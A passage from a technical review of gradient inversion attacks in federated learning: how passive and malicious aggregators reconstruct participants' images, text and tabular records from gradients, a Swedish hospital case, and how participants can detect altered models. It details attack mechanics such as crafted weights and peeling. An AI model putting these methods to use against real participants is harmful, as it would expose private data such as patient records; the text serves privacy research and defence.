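| Swin-T | Two ImageNet images | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | One ImageNet image | Faint overall colour |
| MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | One ImageNet image | Almost entirely noise |
| Swin-T, SwinV2-T | One small image, with the model adapted to low resolution | An accurate copy |
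| ResNet-18, pre-activation design | 16 small images | Recognisable content |
| ResNet-18, post-activation design | 16 small images | Nothing meaningful |
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR (object detectors) | One image, normal training | Noise or faint colour |
| YOLOv8-nano | One image, inference mode | Faint but visible structure |

The two ResNet-18 designs are the same size and differ only in the order of operations inside each block. According to the researchers, much of the resistance to inversion comes from normalisation, the step that rescales values as they pass through a network. In normal training, batch normalisation, a common type, rescales each batch by that batch's own mean and variance, which ties the gradient to the input in a complicated way. In inference mode it uses fixed numbers, which makes inversion easier.

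Normalisation can also leak information. A participant may return a running mean that is 90% the old value, which the aggregator sent, and 10% the mean of its own batch. If the old value was 2.0 and the participant returns 2.1, the aggregator can calculate that the batch mean was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. Valadi and colleagues added this calculation to their attack and got better reconstructions from the vulnerable ResNet-18, so their failures elsewhere are less likely to be due to a weak attack.

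An attack can fail because the gradient lacks the information or because the search doesn't find it. To tell these apart, the researchers moved in small steps along a straight line from random noise to the true image. At each point, they checked whether any of ten random steps of the same length improved the gradient match more than the step towards the image. For the three object detectors in normal training, at least one random step did better 88% to 97% of the time, so the gradient match would have given a search starting from noise almost no guidance.

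The test was less conclusive for the classifiers. On small images, the step towards the target nearly always won for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, yet the attack failed. At ImageNet resolution, that step won for every model, including the resistant ones, so the only evidence of resistance there is that the attacks failed.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstructing images in this way is "improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations", even when the update comes from a single image. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, although they used only one target image per setting. They excluded altered models and learned priors, meaning knowledge of what images look like that the attacker gets from another trained network. They acknowledge that GradViT, an earlier attack with such a prior, reconstructed full-size images from the gradients of a vision transformer.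 They also warn that common setups in medical imaging, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. This is a large exception, because hospitals are among the main users of federated learning. Most of the researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software.

An operator can also choose a model that leaks more data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studies vision transformers that participants adapt with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. Guo and colleagues had recovered low-resolution images in this setting but failed with high-resolution ones. In the newer attack, the server specifies the architecture, including trainable positional embeddings (numbers that encode where each part of an image belongs). The paper finds that these embeddings make the data easier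 to recover without hurting performance. It classes the server as honest but curious because the server announces the design in advance and follows the protocol. A participant would have no obvious reason to object to a design that performs well.

### Recovering whole batches with algebra

Guo and colleagues go too far in suggesting that participants can train "without worrying about being attacked by current GIA methods" (GIA stands for gradient inversion attack) if they use large batches, several local steps and complex networks, and check the model they receive. Their experiments cover only images, and they assume that only a malicious server can carry out exact, algebraic attacks, although an honest-but-curious server can carry out some of them too.

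These attacks use the gradients of a whole linear layer at once. If a batch has $b$ records, the weight gradient is a product of two smaller matrices:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\, X^{\top}$$

The columns of $X$ are the $b$ inputs, and $\partial L/\partial Z$ has one row per neuron and one column per record. Each row of the weight gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the same $b$ inputs. With 20 records of 1,000 values each, all the rows lie in a 20-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space, so the gradient has low rank.

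The aggregator can easily find this slice, but must then find the 20 records inside it. Standard methods factor the gradient as $UV$, but $UQ$ and $Q^{-1}V$ have the same product for any invertible $b \times b$ matrix $Q$. Only one choice of $Q$ gives the real records, up to reordering and rescaling.

*SPEAR* (2024) finds $Q$ by looking for zeros in $\partial L/\partial Z$. A ReLU blocks the gradient wherever $z$ is negative, so about half the entries are zero, and a wrong $Q$ would almost never produce so many. The attack picks a few rows of $U$ at random, assumes that they correspond to zeros for one record, and solves for the matching column of $Q$. It keeps the columns that produce many zeros, then checks that the recovered records would activate the right neurons. This was the first passive attack shown to recover complete batches of more than one record exactly.

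The random picking limits the batch size. Determining one column takes $b-1$ rows, each with about an even chance of being zero for a given record. All of them are zero about once in 512 tries for a batch of 10, but only about once in 17 million for a batch of 25. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaces this step with dictionary learning, a family of methods for factoring a matrix when one factor has many zeros. According to *No More Guessing*, exact passive attacks now handle batches of up to about 200 records.

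The batch must also be no larger than the number of inputs or the number of neurons, because otherwise the gradient may not have low rank. This condition is easy to meet for a small colour image, which has about 3,000 values, but a patient table with 15 columns would limit the batch to 15 records.

The algebra can also assist a search. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) takes constraints of this kind from the gradients of fully connected layers and adds them to the search as penalties, which other search-based attacks can also use. Valadi and colleagues did not test such penalties, so their results do not establish how well an attack combining algebra and search would work.

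### Text from transformer gradients

The same low-rank structure gives a passive aggregator much better results on text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The aggregator has the same lookup table. Linear maps in each transformer layer process one vector per token, so their gradients reveal the space that the vectors span, as long as the batch has fewer tokens than each vector has entries.

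An earlier attack, DAGER, checks each token in the vocabulary and keeps those whose vectors lie in that space. This works well with precise gradients, but with a little rounding or noise, the true tokens' vectors fall just outside the space and the test rejects them.

Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. Their attack starts from random but realistic embeddings, runs them through the model's first 15 layers and adjusts them until the resulting vectors lie as close as possible to the spaces that the gradients reveal. If $z^l$ is a token's vector at layer $l$, scaled to length one, and $P^l$ projects a vector onto the revealed space, the attack minimises

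$$\sum_{l} \lVert z^l - P^l z^l \rVert^2$$

It then replaces each embedding with the nearest one in the vocabulary. This turns a nearly correct embedding into exactly the right token, whereas small errors in reconstructed pixels remain.

The method depends on the type of model. In a decoder, which most chatbots use, each token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, so the attack can recover a passage one token at a time. In an encoder, each vector depends on the whole passage, so the attack has to recover all the tokens together. It tends to find the same passage several times unless it includes a second term, which Kalikman and colleagues add to make the recovered vectors cover the whole revealed space. In one test, removing that term lowered token recovery from 72% to 41%.

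They tested the attack on two Google models, the decoder Gemma-3-4B-IT and the encoder EmbeddingGemma-300M, using Wikipedia passages. The table shows results for 16-token passages. Token recovery is ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap between recovered and true tokens. The ordered score is ROUGE-L, which also requires the tokens to be in the right order.

| Passages in the batch | Decoder, token recovery | Decoder with noise of 0.001, token recovery | Encoder, token recovery | Encoder, ordered score |
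|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 71.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 38.1% | 87.8% | 75.9% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 27.8% | 80.9% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 19.4% | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| 16 | – | – | 60.3% | 50.7% |

Without noise, DAGER did almost as well on the decoder, at 86% to 94%, but it recovered nothing with any of the tested noise in the gradients. It also failed when participants stored their gradients in BF16, a common lower-precision format, while TIGER's recovery for four passages fell only from 99.1% to 94.5%. A federation using BF16 would therefore have looked safe against DAGER, the older attack.

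The paper's introduction reports recovery above 70% at the highest noise level, but only for a single passage. Noise does hinder recovery with larger batches, though the protection it gives also depends on who adds it.

The encoder attack does worse on longer passages. With one passage of 256 tokens, it recovered 64.5% of the tokens but scored only 26.5% when order counted. An aggregator would get many of the right words in the wrong order, but those words could still reveal a name or a diagnosis.

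These results do not carry over to every kind of text training. The attacker used the gradient of a single batch, as in FedSGD, and had to know the number of passages in the batch and the length of each. The largest batches had 256 tokens in total. Once the number of tokens reaches the length of the model's internal vectors, the revealed space is the whole space, so the attacker can't use it to rule anything out. Those vectors typically have several hundred to several thousand entries, and eight passages of 512 tokens contain 4,096 tokens. The attack is a serious threat to participants who fine-tune a language model on a few short texts at a time, such as messages or clinical notes, but a much smaller one to those who use large batches.

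### The Swedish healthcare pilot

In 2022, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital asked IMY, Sweden's privacy authority, whether federated learning would amount to sharing patient data. The two healthcare providers wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Each would train a model on its own records, using variables such as age, sex and length of stay, and a central server would combine the weights. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project. The providers set up a trial system but did not use real patient data.

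Valadi and colleagues use this case to show why accurate risk assessments matter. They say IMY found that gradient inversion could expose sensitive information in the local weights, so "the project was not extended". One of the researchers works at AI Sweden.

The authority's own report, IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), describes a different danger, in which one healthcare provider attacks the other through membership inference or model inversion. Both attacks require the finished shared model and the attacker's own patient records, but not the other provider's update.

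In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It feeds the shared model its own patients' records and some invented ones, and trains a second model to distinguish the two groups using the shared model's predictions. It then applies the second model to similar records and removes its own patients from the matches. In model inversion, as IMY describes it, the attacker changes the values in a made-up record until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, and concludes that the record was probably in the training data. That conclusion is weak because the record may describe a typical high-risk patient rather than a real one.

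The providers estimated that such an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks of work. IMY's *English Summary* calls it "possible, albeit cumbersome". IMY concluded that this possibility meant the providers would be disclosing personal data to each other, and Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret. IMY did not examine whether an exception to secrecy might apply, and it stressed that its conclusion did not cover all forms of federated learning. It suggested simpler models, less overtraining and differential privacy as possible remedies.

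IMY wrote little about the aggregator in its report. It noted that the local weights might "remember" patient data and carry it to the central server, but it did not analyse who would be legally responsible for that server. The server would have received each provider's weights separately, and neither provider would have seen as much of the other's weights.

Valadi and colleagues write that Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, as long as projects assess the specific risks. They cite *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), a report by Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, a government inquiry into privacy-enhancing technology in public administration. Their experiments cannot provide that assessment for a project like the Swedish one, because the team tested only image models and leaves open whether the results apply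 to tabular data.

People can see whether a reconstructed photo or sentence makes sense, but a passive attacker who reconstructs a table has a harder time checking it, because a false patient record can look as plausible as a true one. *No More Guessing* describes an earlier passive attack in which the attacker repeats the search 10 to 30 times and trusts only the quarter of the values that vary least between runs. The attacker still gets an incomplete record and has no proof that it is right.

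## What an aggregator can extract by altering the model it sends out

An honest-but-curious aggregator has only the gradients from ordinary training, each of which mixes many records when the batch is large. A malicious aggregator can choose the model's weights to control which records activate which neurons, then separate the records with simple arithmetic. Some of these attacks recover thousands of records exactly, including tabular records, which passive attacks reconstruct poorly.

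### Subtracting one neuron from another

In the two-record example, a neuron that responds to both (0.2, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.1) gives the aggregator only their weighted mean, (0.433, 0.5). Now suppose the aggregator gives two neurons the same weights, (1, 1), so that each adds up a record's values, which total 0.9 for (0.2, 0.7) and 1.0 for (0.9, 0.1). A neuron with a bias of −0.85 responds to both records, while one with a bias of −0.95 responds only to (0.9, 0.1).

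| Neuron | Responds to | Bias gradient | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias −0.85 | Both records | −0.75 | (−0.325, −0.375) |
| Bias −0.95 | (0.9, 0.1) only | −0.25 | (−0.225, −0.025) |
| Difference | | −0.5 | (−0.1, −0.35) |

Dividing the two differences gives (0.2, 0.7). The other record comes directly from the neuron with a bias of −0.95. A larger batch would not protect the participant much. If it contained 1,000 more records with sums above 0.95, they would all activate both neurons, and the subtraction would remove them.

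The subtraction works only if each shared record contributes equally to both neurons. A record's contribution to a neuron's gradients depends on the outgoing weights, which connect that neuron to the next layer. If the −0.95 neuron had outgoing weights twice as large, its gradients would double and the subtraction would give (−0.5, 1.3), which is not a real record. The aggregator can avoid this by giving both neurons the same outgoing weights, or by dividing each gradient by a scale factor it knows.

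Exactly one record must also fall between the two thresholds. As with plain division, its gradient must not be zero, and the layer must come first or follow layers that pass their input through unchanged. The participant should take only one step, as in FedSGD, because each local step in FedAvg changes the weights and shifts the thresholds.

### Sorting, trapping and amplifying records

In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) built this subtraction into a layer that sorts records into bins. They put a linear layer and a ReLU in front of an ordinary network. Every neuron in the layer measures the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness, but each has a different threshold. An image activates every neuron whose threshold is below its brightness, so subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution from images whose brightness falls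 between their thresholds.

To make the bins equally likely, the aggregator has to know roughly how brightness varies across the participants' images, which it can estimate from a small set of similar ones. If $n$ images fall independently into $k$ equally likely bins, each image has a bin to itself with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-1}$$

If the server adds a layer that sorts 64 images into 128 equally likely bins, each image has a 61% chance of being alone in its bin, which lets the server recover it. Fowl and colleagues ran a test of that size on ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-18 behind the added layer, and recovered most of the batch almost perfectly.

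An aggregator can also use the layer to try to extract a single record. With two bins, one very narrow, the layer adds only about 1% to the size of a ResNet-18. With this setup, the researchers extracted one exact photograph from a gradient averaged over 16,384 images. It showed a minibus with a legible licence plate, which they blanked out before publication. They estimate that a well-chosen bin yields one record from every four batches on average, however large the batches are.

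This attack usually requires a change to the architecture, although new weights are enough if the model already has a large linear layer. An inserted layer can hold ordinary random weights and train normally until the aggregator sends the crafted ones. The attacker could also be a customer rather than the server's operator. Fowl and colleagues consider services that let outside organisations train their own models through an established federated learning system. A malicious customer could choose the architecture and weights without changing the software on participants' devices.

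In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), Boenisch and colleagues change only the model's weights. Their "trap weights" are random, half positive and half negative, with the negative ones slightly larger in magnitude. A uniformly grey image therefore produces a negative $z$, which the ReLU sets to zero. An image activates a neuron only if it happens to be bright where that neuron's weights are positive. Some neurons then respond to only one image, which the aggregator recovers by division.

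According to *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025), the aggregator needs some representative data to tune these weights. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that with 1,000 neurons, the attack recovers about half of a batch of 100 records, and a smaller share of larger batches.

Diana and colleagues proved that any attack that isolates records with single neurons has this problem. A neuron divides the space of possible records with a flat boundary, so it can isolate only records at the outer edge of the batch. With the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, one threshold can separate 0.2 or 0.9 from the rest, but never 0.5. Most records in a table with few columns lie in the interior. With two normally distributed columns, the expected number of recoverable records grows no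 faster than the square root of the logarithm of the batch size. Subtracting parallel neurons avoids this limit, because the strip between two boundaries can contain an interior record.

In *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (2022), Wen, Geiping and colleagues make one record dominate the gradient by altering the final layer, which scores the classes. Suppose this raised the bias gradient for (0.2, 0.7) from −0.5 to −50 and left the one for (0.9, 0.1) at −0.25. Dividing the summed weight gradient by the summed bias gradient would then give (0.203, 0.697), close to the target. The aggregator feeds the amplified gradient into an ordinary search, which works better when one image supplies most of the signal.

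To do this, the attacker must estimate how one feature varies. Diana and colleagues note that Wen's team assumed a normal distribution, which may be reasonable for images but is often wrong for tabular data, where a column may contain only yes or no.

### Searching for the thresholds

Diana and colleagues designed an attack that finds the thresholds over several rounds. The aggregator needs no sample data, only upper and lower limits for the values, which it often knows because participants rescale their data to a fixed range before training. The search has four steps:

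1. The aggregator picks a random direction, gives those weights to every neuron in the first layer, and spreads the neurons' thresholds evenly over the possible range. Each threshold corresponds to a hyperplane, the flat boundary between records that activate the neuron and records that do not.
2. The participant returns its gradient, and the aggregator compares neighbouring neurons. If their ratios are equal, no record lies between them, and it discards that interval.
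3. In the next round, it places new thresholds inside the remaining intervals. It repeats this until each interval is narrower than a chosen width, $\varepsilon$.
4. Starting from the end where only one record activates a neuron, it recovers the records in order, subtracting the ones it already has.

For this to work, a record's contribution must not change as the thresholds move. In a two-layer classifier, a record with label $y$ that activates neuron $i$ contributes

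$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = -w_{y,i} + \sum_{k} w_{k,i}\, p_k$$

Here $w_{k,i}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to class $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives class $k$. These probabilities normally depend on everything in the network, including the thresholds. The aggregator holds them constant by adding the same enormous bias to every class score. A later implementation used $10^{30}$, which is so large that rounding erases the real scores and every class gets the same probability. The aggregator also gives all the neurons identical outgoing weights, which makes the shared records cancel.

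With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered whole batches of up to 1,024 ImageNet images in ten rounds. The researchers also tested it on HARUS, a smartphone motion dataset with 561 columns. The next table compares the share of 4,096 HARUS records that this attack and trap weights each recovered over the same number of rounds.

| Rounds | Hyperplane search | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.07% |
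| 5 | 31.9% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 0.62% |
| 30 | 99.1% | 1.38% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 2.23% |

The search starts slowly because the first round does little more than locate the occupied intervals. Each later round narrows them further, whereas trap weights are effectively a new random guess each time.

This attack suits a federation of hospitals better than one of phones, because the same participant has to return for many rounds and compute a single gradient over the same full dataset each time. A phone may take part only once. The altered model is useless as a classifier while the attack runs, so to keep training going, the aggregator could send it only to the target and send the normal model to everyone else. This is a form of the model inconsistency that Pasquini and colleagues exploited.

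### Certifying that a record is real

The hyperplane search shows whether an interval contains any records, but not whether it contains one or several. If two records lie closer together than $\varepsilon$ along the chosen direction, the search stops before separating them and returns a mixture, which is hard to spot in tabular data.

*No More Guessing* describes the same group's next attack, VGIA, which solves this problem. After each round, the aggregator randomly changes the final layer's weights, which changes how much each record contributes. It also divides the occupied intervals into smaller ones, then checks whether it can rebuild an interval's old gradient difference from the smaller intervals' new differences.

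Suppose the records (0.2, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.1) share an interval. In one round they contribute −0.5 and −0.25, so the weight gradients differ by (−0.325, −0.375). In the next round, the new final weights change the contributions to −0.4 and −0.3. If the records still share an interval, the difference becomes (−0.35, −0.31). This is not a multiple of the old difference, so the aggregator knows that more than one record contributed to it.

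If a new threshold separates the two records, the aggregator gets (−0.08, −0.28) and (−0.27, −0.03). Multiplying the first by 1.25 and the second by about 0.83, then adding the results, gives the old value exactly. The aggregator can then certify both records and stop searching there.

The proof assumes that the records in an interval are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. An interval that holds more records than the table has columns cannot meet this condition. The aggregator also has to control how the later layers respond, which it can do with positive weights and biases that keep all their ReLUs switched on.

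The researchers attacked a three-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, again using one gradient over the participant's full dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | What VGIA recovered |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | Californian census records | All 2,048 records in 11 rounds, with certification in round 12 |
| King County Housing | House sales | All records within 11 rounds |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour images | All images within 12 rounds |
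| HARUS | Smartphone motion data | Not all records, because of numerical errors |

On the census data, the older search needed 20 rounds even with the ideal value of $\varepsilon$, which a real attacker would not know. After four rounds it had nearly 1,000 correct records but also about 430 false ones. With a poorly chosen $\varepsilon$, it never recovered more than 1,000 of the housing records and returned about 420 false ones. VGIA produced no false records in the census test. It also recovers the value the model is learning to predict, such as a person's income, by finding the value that best explains the gradient.

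FedAvg weakens VGIA but does not stop it. The next table gives the results for 1,024 census records after 30 rounds of attack, averaged over repeated runs.

| Local passes over the data | Local batch size | Correct records | False records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 560 | 18 |
| 1 | 512 | 804 | 182 |
| 5 | 128 | 259 | 27 |
| 5 | 512 | 547 | 138 |

Local training steps move the weights, which creates noise that the aggregator can mistake for a record. Up to about a fifth of the records it accepts are then false, so the certificate no longer guarantees that a record is real. The tests used a small learning rate, 0.0001, which keeps the weights close to their crafted values. This favours the attacker, but it is realistic where the aggregator sets the learning rate.

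### Recovering a batch in one round

An attack published by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi in September 2026 doesn't need repeated rounds. The aggregator starts with any neuron that responds to only one record. It recovers that record, calculates what the record contributed to the other neurons, and subtracts those contributions. Some neurons that responded to two records now have only one left, so the aggregator can recover more records and repeat the process. The researchers call this peeling.

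In the two-record example, the aggregator first recovers (0.9, 0.1) from the −0.95 neuron. It then runs that record through its own copy of the model to calculate the record's contribution to the −0.85 neuron, and removes that contribution. The neurons do not need matching weights, because the aggregator calculates each contribution instead of relying on cancellation. Peeling also gets around the limit Diana and colleagues proved, because removing the outer records exposes the ones inside.

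To calculate a contribution, the aggregator needs the record's label. If neuron $j$ responds to only one record in a batch of $B$, its bias gradient is

$$h_j = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_k J_{kj}\, p_k - J_{yj}\right)$$

where $J_{kj}$ is how much the score for class $k$ changes with the neuron's $z$. The aggregator can compute everything except the label $y$, so it tries each label until the two sides match. This also checks the record itself, because a mixture such as (0.433, 0.5) would not match under any label. One false record would corrupt every later subtraction, so the check is essential.

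Peeling works best if a few neurons respond to one record and many respond to two or three. Suitable proportions come from Luby Transform codes, which rebuild a message after some of its pieces go missing. In the basic version, half the neurons respond to two records and a sixth respond to three. The aggregator gets close to these proportions by adjusting the biases. In one variant of the attack, it sets the biases using a batch of similar data, while in another it only assumes that the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

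Peeling can also work on an unaltered model, because some neurons respond to few records by chance. The table shows the share of records recovered from a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer.

| Dataset | Unaltered model, batch of 64 | Unaltered model, batch of 128 | Unaltered model, batch of 256 | Biases set with similar data, batch of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% | 53.8% |
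| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% | 58.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% | 34.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 63.7% |

When the attacker had similar data to set the biases, the attack recovered every record in HARUS batches of up to 512. Without such data, it recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet images but only about 11% of a HARUS batch of the same size.

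The paper overstates its results for unaltered models. Its conclusion gives recovery rates of 94% to 100% for batches of up to 128, but those rates hold for ImageNet and not for CIFAR-10 or MNIST. The abstract refers to an "honestly trained network", but the tests used random starting weights, so they show how much an unaltered model leaks in the first round of training, not in later rounds.

The attack recovers unusual records first, because they activate neurons that rarely respond to anything else. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61 before it stopped, when no neuron responded to exactly one of the remaining images. The first images it recovered were noticeably darker and less typical than the rest. In medical data, patients with rare conditions might be the most exposed.

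Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested only FedSGD, and the attack requires a fully connected first layer followed by a ReLU. Many image models start with convolutional layers, which they leave to future work. Within these limits, the attack is a greater threat to phones than VGIA is, because it can recover most of a participant's batch even if the participant takes part only once.

### Fine-tuning with small added modules

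Participants who adapt a large pretrained model often freeze it and train only a few added weights, so the aggregator receives far fewer gradients. The aggregator can still extract their data if it also supplies the frozen model, as it usually does, because it can craft the whole model to carry their data to the added weights.

PEFTLeak (2025) targets adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model. The aggregator sets the frozen weights so that each patch of an image reaches the adapter unchanged. It chooses the adapter's weights and biases so that no two patches activate the same neurons. The aggregator can then recover the patches by dividing the gradients.

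This does not work on LoRA, because no ReLU or similar function normally follows its added weights. Those weights are the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is typically between 1 and 64. DAGER, the passive attack on text, fails on LoRA if the number of tokens in the batch exceeds the rank, as it usually does with even a few sentences.

*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) showed that a malicious aggregator can still recover the text. Language models add a positional code to each token's embedding to mark its position. The attack replaces these codes with ones that contain two numbers with magnitudes of about 100, in different places for each position, whereas ordinary embedding values lie between −1 and 1. The crafted layers pass the tokens through unchanged, and the gradient for each column of $B$ becomes a weighted sum dominated by the token at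 one chosen position. The aggregator rescales the result, subtracts the positional code and looks up the word.

The attack can recover four tokens from a LoRA matrix of rank 4, so it uses four layers to recover a 16-token passage. Choosing a lower rank gives little protection, because the aggregator can use more layers. On passages of this length from five datasets, the attack recovered nearly all the text with the encoders RoBERTa and the smaller BERT model, and did slightly worse with the larger BERT model.

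When a batch contains several passages, the gradients contain an average of the embeddings at each position, and the aggregator has to find words that fit that average. The ranges below cover the five datasets.

| Passages in the batch | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 8 | 97.8–99.8% |
| 16 | 85.8–91.1% |
| 32 | 60.2–66.3% |
| 64 | 41.6–52.2% |

A batch of 64 such passages has 1,024 tokens, so the attack works far beyond DAGER's limit. It recovers less from longer passages. Sami and colleagues did not try to keep the model accurate, and the crafted model predicts one class with near certainty, whatever the text. They argue that participants may not notice because training often runs in the background, and that by the time accuracy drops, the aggregator already has the data. They cite an earlier attack by Feng and Tramèr as a stealthier one that preserves performance, although it applies to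 full fine-tuning.

The attack on LoRA in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, published in November 2026, relies on trainable positional embeddings that the aggregator's design adds to every layer of the vision transformer, and it does not alter the weights. The aggregator then searches for the client's images using a generator trained on similar pictures.

For single CIFAR-10 images, the added embeddings raised the average similarity to the original (SSIM) from 0.34 to 0.79. Both results used the same generator, so the improvement must come from the extra gradients rather than from what the generator had learned about how images look. On 128-by-128-pixel celebrity photographs, SSIM rose from 0.24 to 0.59.

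The researchers also compared their attack with PEFTLeak on CIFAR-10. The table gives the SSIM for each.

| Images in the batch | PEFTLeak | Added positional embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.790 |
| 4 | 0.765 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.660 | 0.244 |
| 32 | 0.585 | 0.110 |

The newer attack is clearly weaker on larger batches by this measure, although a measure of perceived similarity favours it at every size. It also does poorly under FedAvg, with an SSIM of 0.22 to 0.24 when each participant trains on 16 images. In the same researchers' tests of a full training run, PEFTLeak recovered nothing once participants had updated the crafted weights, and the model became useless. These results come from a competing team, but they fit PEFTLeak's dependence on precisely chosen weights.

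### Whether an openly leaky design is honest

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* calls its aggregator "honest but curious" because it discloses the design and gives participants a model at least as good as the standard one. An aggregator that sent out a poor model just to extract data would count as malicious.

Fowl and colleagues had already questioned this use of the term in 2021, noting that many attacks described as honest but curious relied on models that leak data unusually easily, such as very wide networks or ones with special activation functions. In their view, such choices "may be seen as *malicious*". Researchers also disagree about which powers a malicious aggregator has. The one in *No More Guessing* can set any weights but cannot add layers or change activation functions, so it has less control over the architecture than the supposedly honest aggregator in *Breaking the Privacy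 Promise*.

An aggregator could announce Fowl's sorting layer as part of the design and let it train normally until it sends the crafted weights, so disclosing a change doesn't show that it is harmless. Improved accuracy is also weak evidence that a change is harmless. The added positional embeddings raised accuracy from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 85.0% on a dataset of car photographs, differences not much larger than the variation between runs. An operator could add the embeddings for this small gain or to extract data, and participants would receive the same model either way.

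The attack fits the usual definition of honest but curious, because the aggregator follows the agreed protocol. But that definition assumes the protocol is already fixed, and here the aggregator wrote it. Participants who are willing to trust an honest but curious aggregator should therefore have someone else choose the architecture, or have it tested for leakage, not just accuracy, before they train.

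## Whether participants can detect an altered model

An aggregator that alters the model has to send it to the targeted participant, who can examine it before training. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that the attacks are impractical because an altered model that extracts a lot of data either contains visible traces or works only under conditions that are rare in real systems. They conclude that these attacks "do not constitute a serious threat" to practical federated learning. Valadi and colleagues leave malicious aggregators out of their study, partly because earlier work found that participants can detect the changes. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* makes the weaker claim that participants may expose the attacks if they inspect or audit the model.

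### Checking the structure and the weights

The simplest check needs no extra code, but it works only if a participant's software already defines the model and the aggregator sends only weights. Wang and Li point out that the standard loading functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow either raise an error when the weights include a layer the model doesn't define or silently ignore that layer. In both cases, an inserted layer such as Fowl's sorting layer never runs.

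An aggregator can use a fully connected layer that the model already has instead of adding one. In image models, however, these layers usually come after many convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. The aggregator can pass the image through the convolutional layers unchanged by giving each filter a single non-zero weight.

Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, detect altered filters by dividing a filter's largest absolute weight by the sum of its other absolute weights. For a filter with one weight of 1 and eight zeros, the ratio is infinite. In eight snapshots of a normally trained network, it stayed below 0.3. The attacker would have to change about 98% of the weights in a ResNet-18, and adding noise to hide the pattern would worsen the reconstructions.

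Some attacks on text models switch off attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information between tokens. They set the query weights to zero and the key weights to an identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Wang and Li suggest inspecting attention layers for such patterns but give no threshold and report no test.

### Measuring whether one record dominates

Wen's attack amplifies one record's gradient until it drowns out the rest of the batch. A participant can look for this after computing its gradients but before sending them. Garov and colleagues proposed a measure called the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio, or D-SNR:

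$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{W} \frac{\max_i \lVert g_i^W \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert g_i^W \rVert - \max_i \lVert g_i^W \rVert}$$

Here $g_i^W$ is record $i$'s gradient for the weights $W$ of one layer, and $\lVert g_i^W \rVert$ is its norm, or length. For each layer, the formula divides the largest norm by the sum of the others. The D-SNR is the highest of these ratios across all layers. The table shows the calculation for one layer and a batch of four records.

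| Situation | Gradient norms | D-SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 4 / 8 = 0.5 |
| Third record amplified 100 times | 2, 3, 400, 3 | 400 / 8 = 50 |
| Sorting layer with one record per bin | 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 | 2 / 4.15 = 0.48 |

In the last row, the four records activate one, two, three and four neurons. If each activation adds a gradient of length 1, the records' gradient norms are the square roots of those numbers, because each neuron has its own weights. D-SNR is measured over the whole layer, which no record dominates, so it looks normal. The aggregator can still recover all four records neuron by neuron, by subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons.

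Wang and Li found the same problem when they ran Fowl's attack on a ResNet-18 with 128 bins. The ratio stayed close to zero in every layer they monitored, below their limit of 1. They add that the measure may also have left out the inserted layer. Looking at the weights would have exposed the attack at once, because all the neurons in that layer had identical weights.

An unaltered model can also have a high D-SNR, for example if it overfits. Garov and colleagues consider this a useful warning, because such a model exposes a record whether or not anyone intended it to.

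They also tried to hide Wen's attack by weakening it. Across four strengths, the attack succeeded on 8% to 77% of batches, but it succeeded without the checks detecting it on at most 8%. This is good evidence for the trade-off that Wang and Li describe, at least for attacks that work by amplifying one record.

### Training the model with a secret decoder

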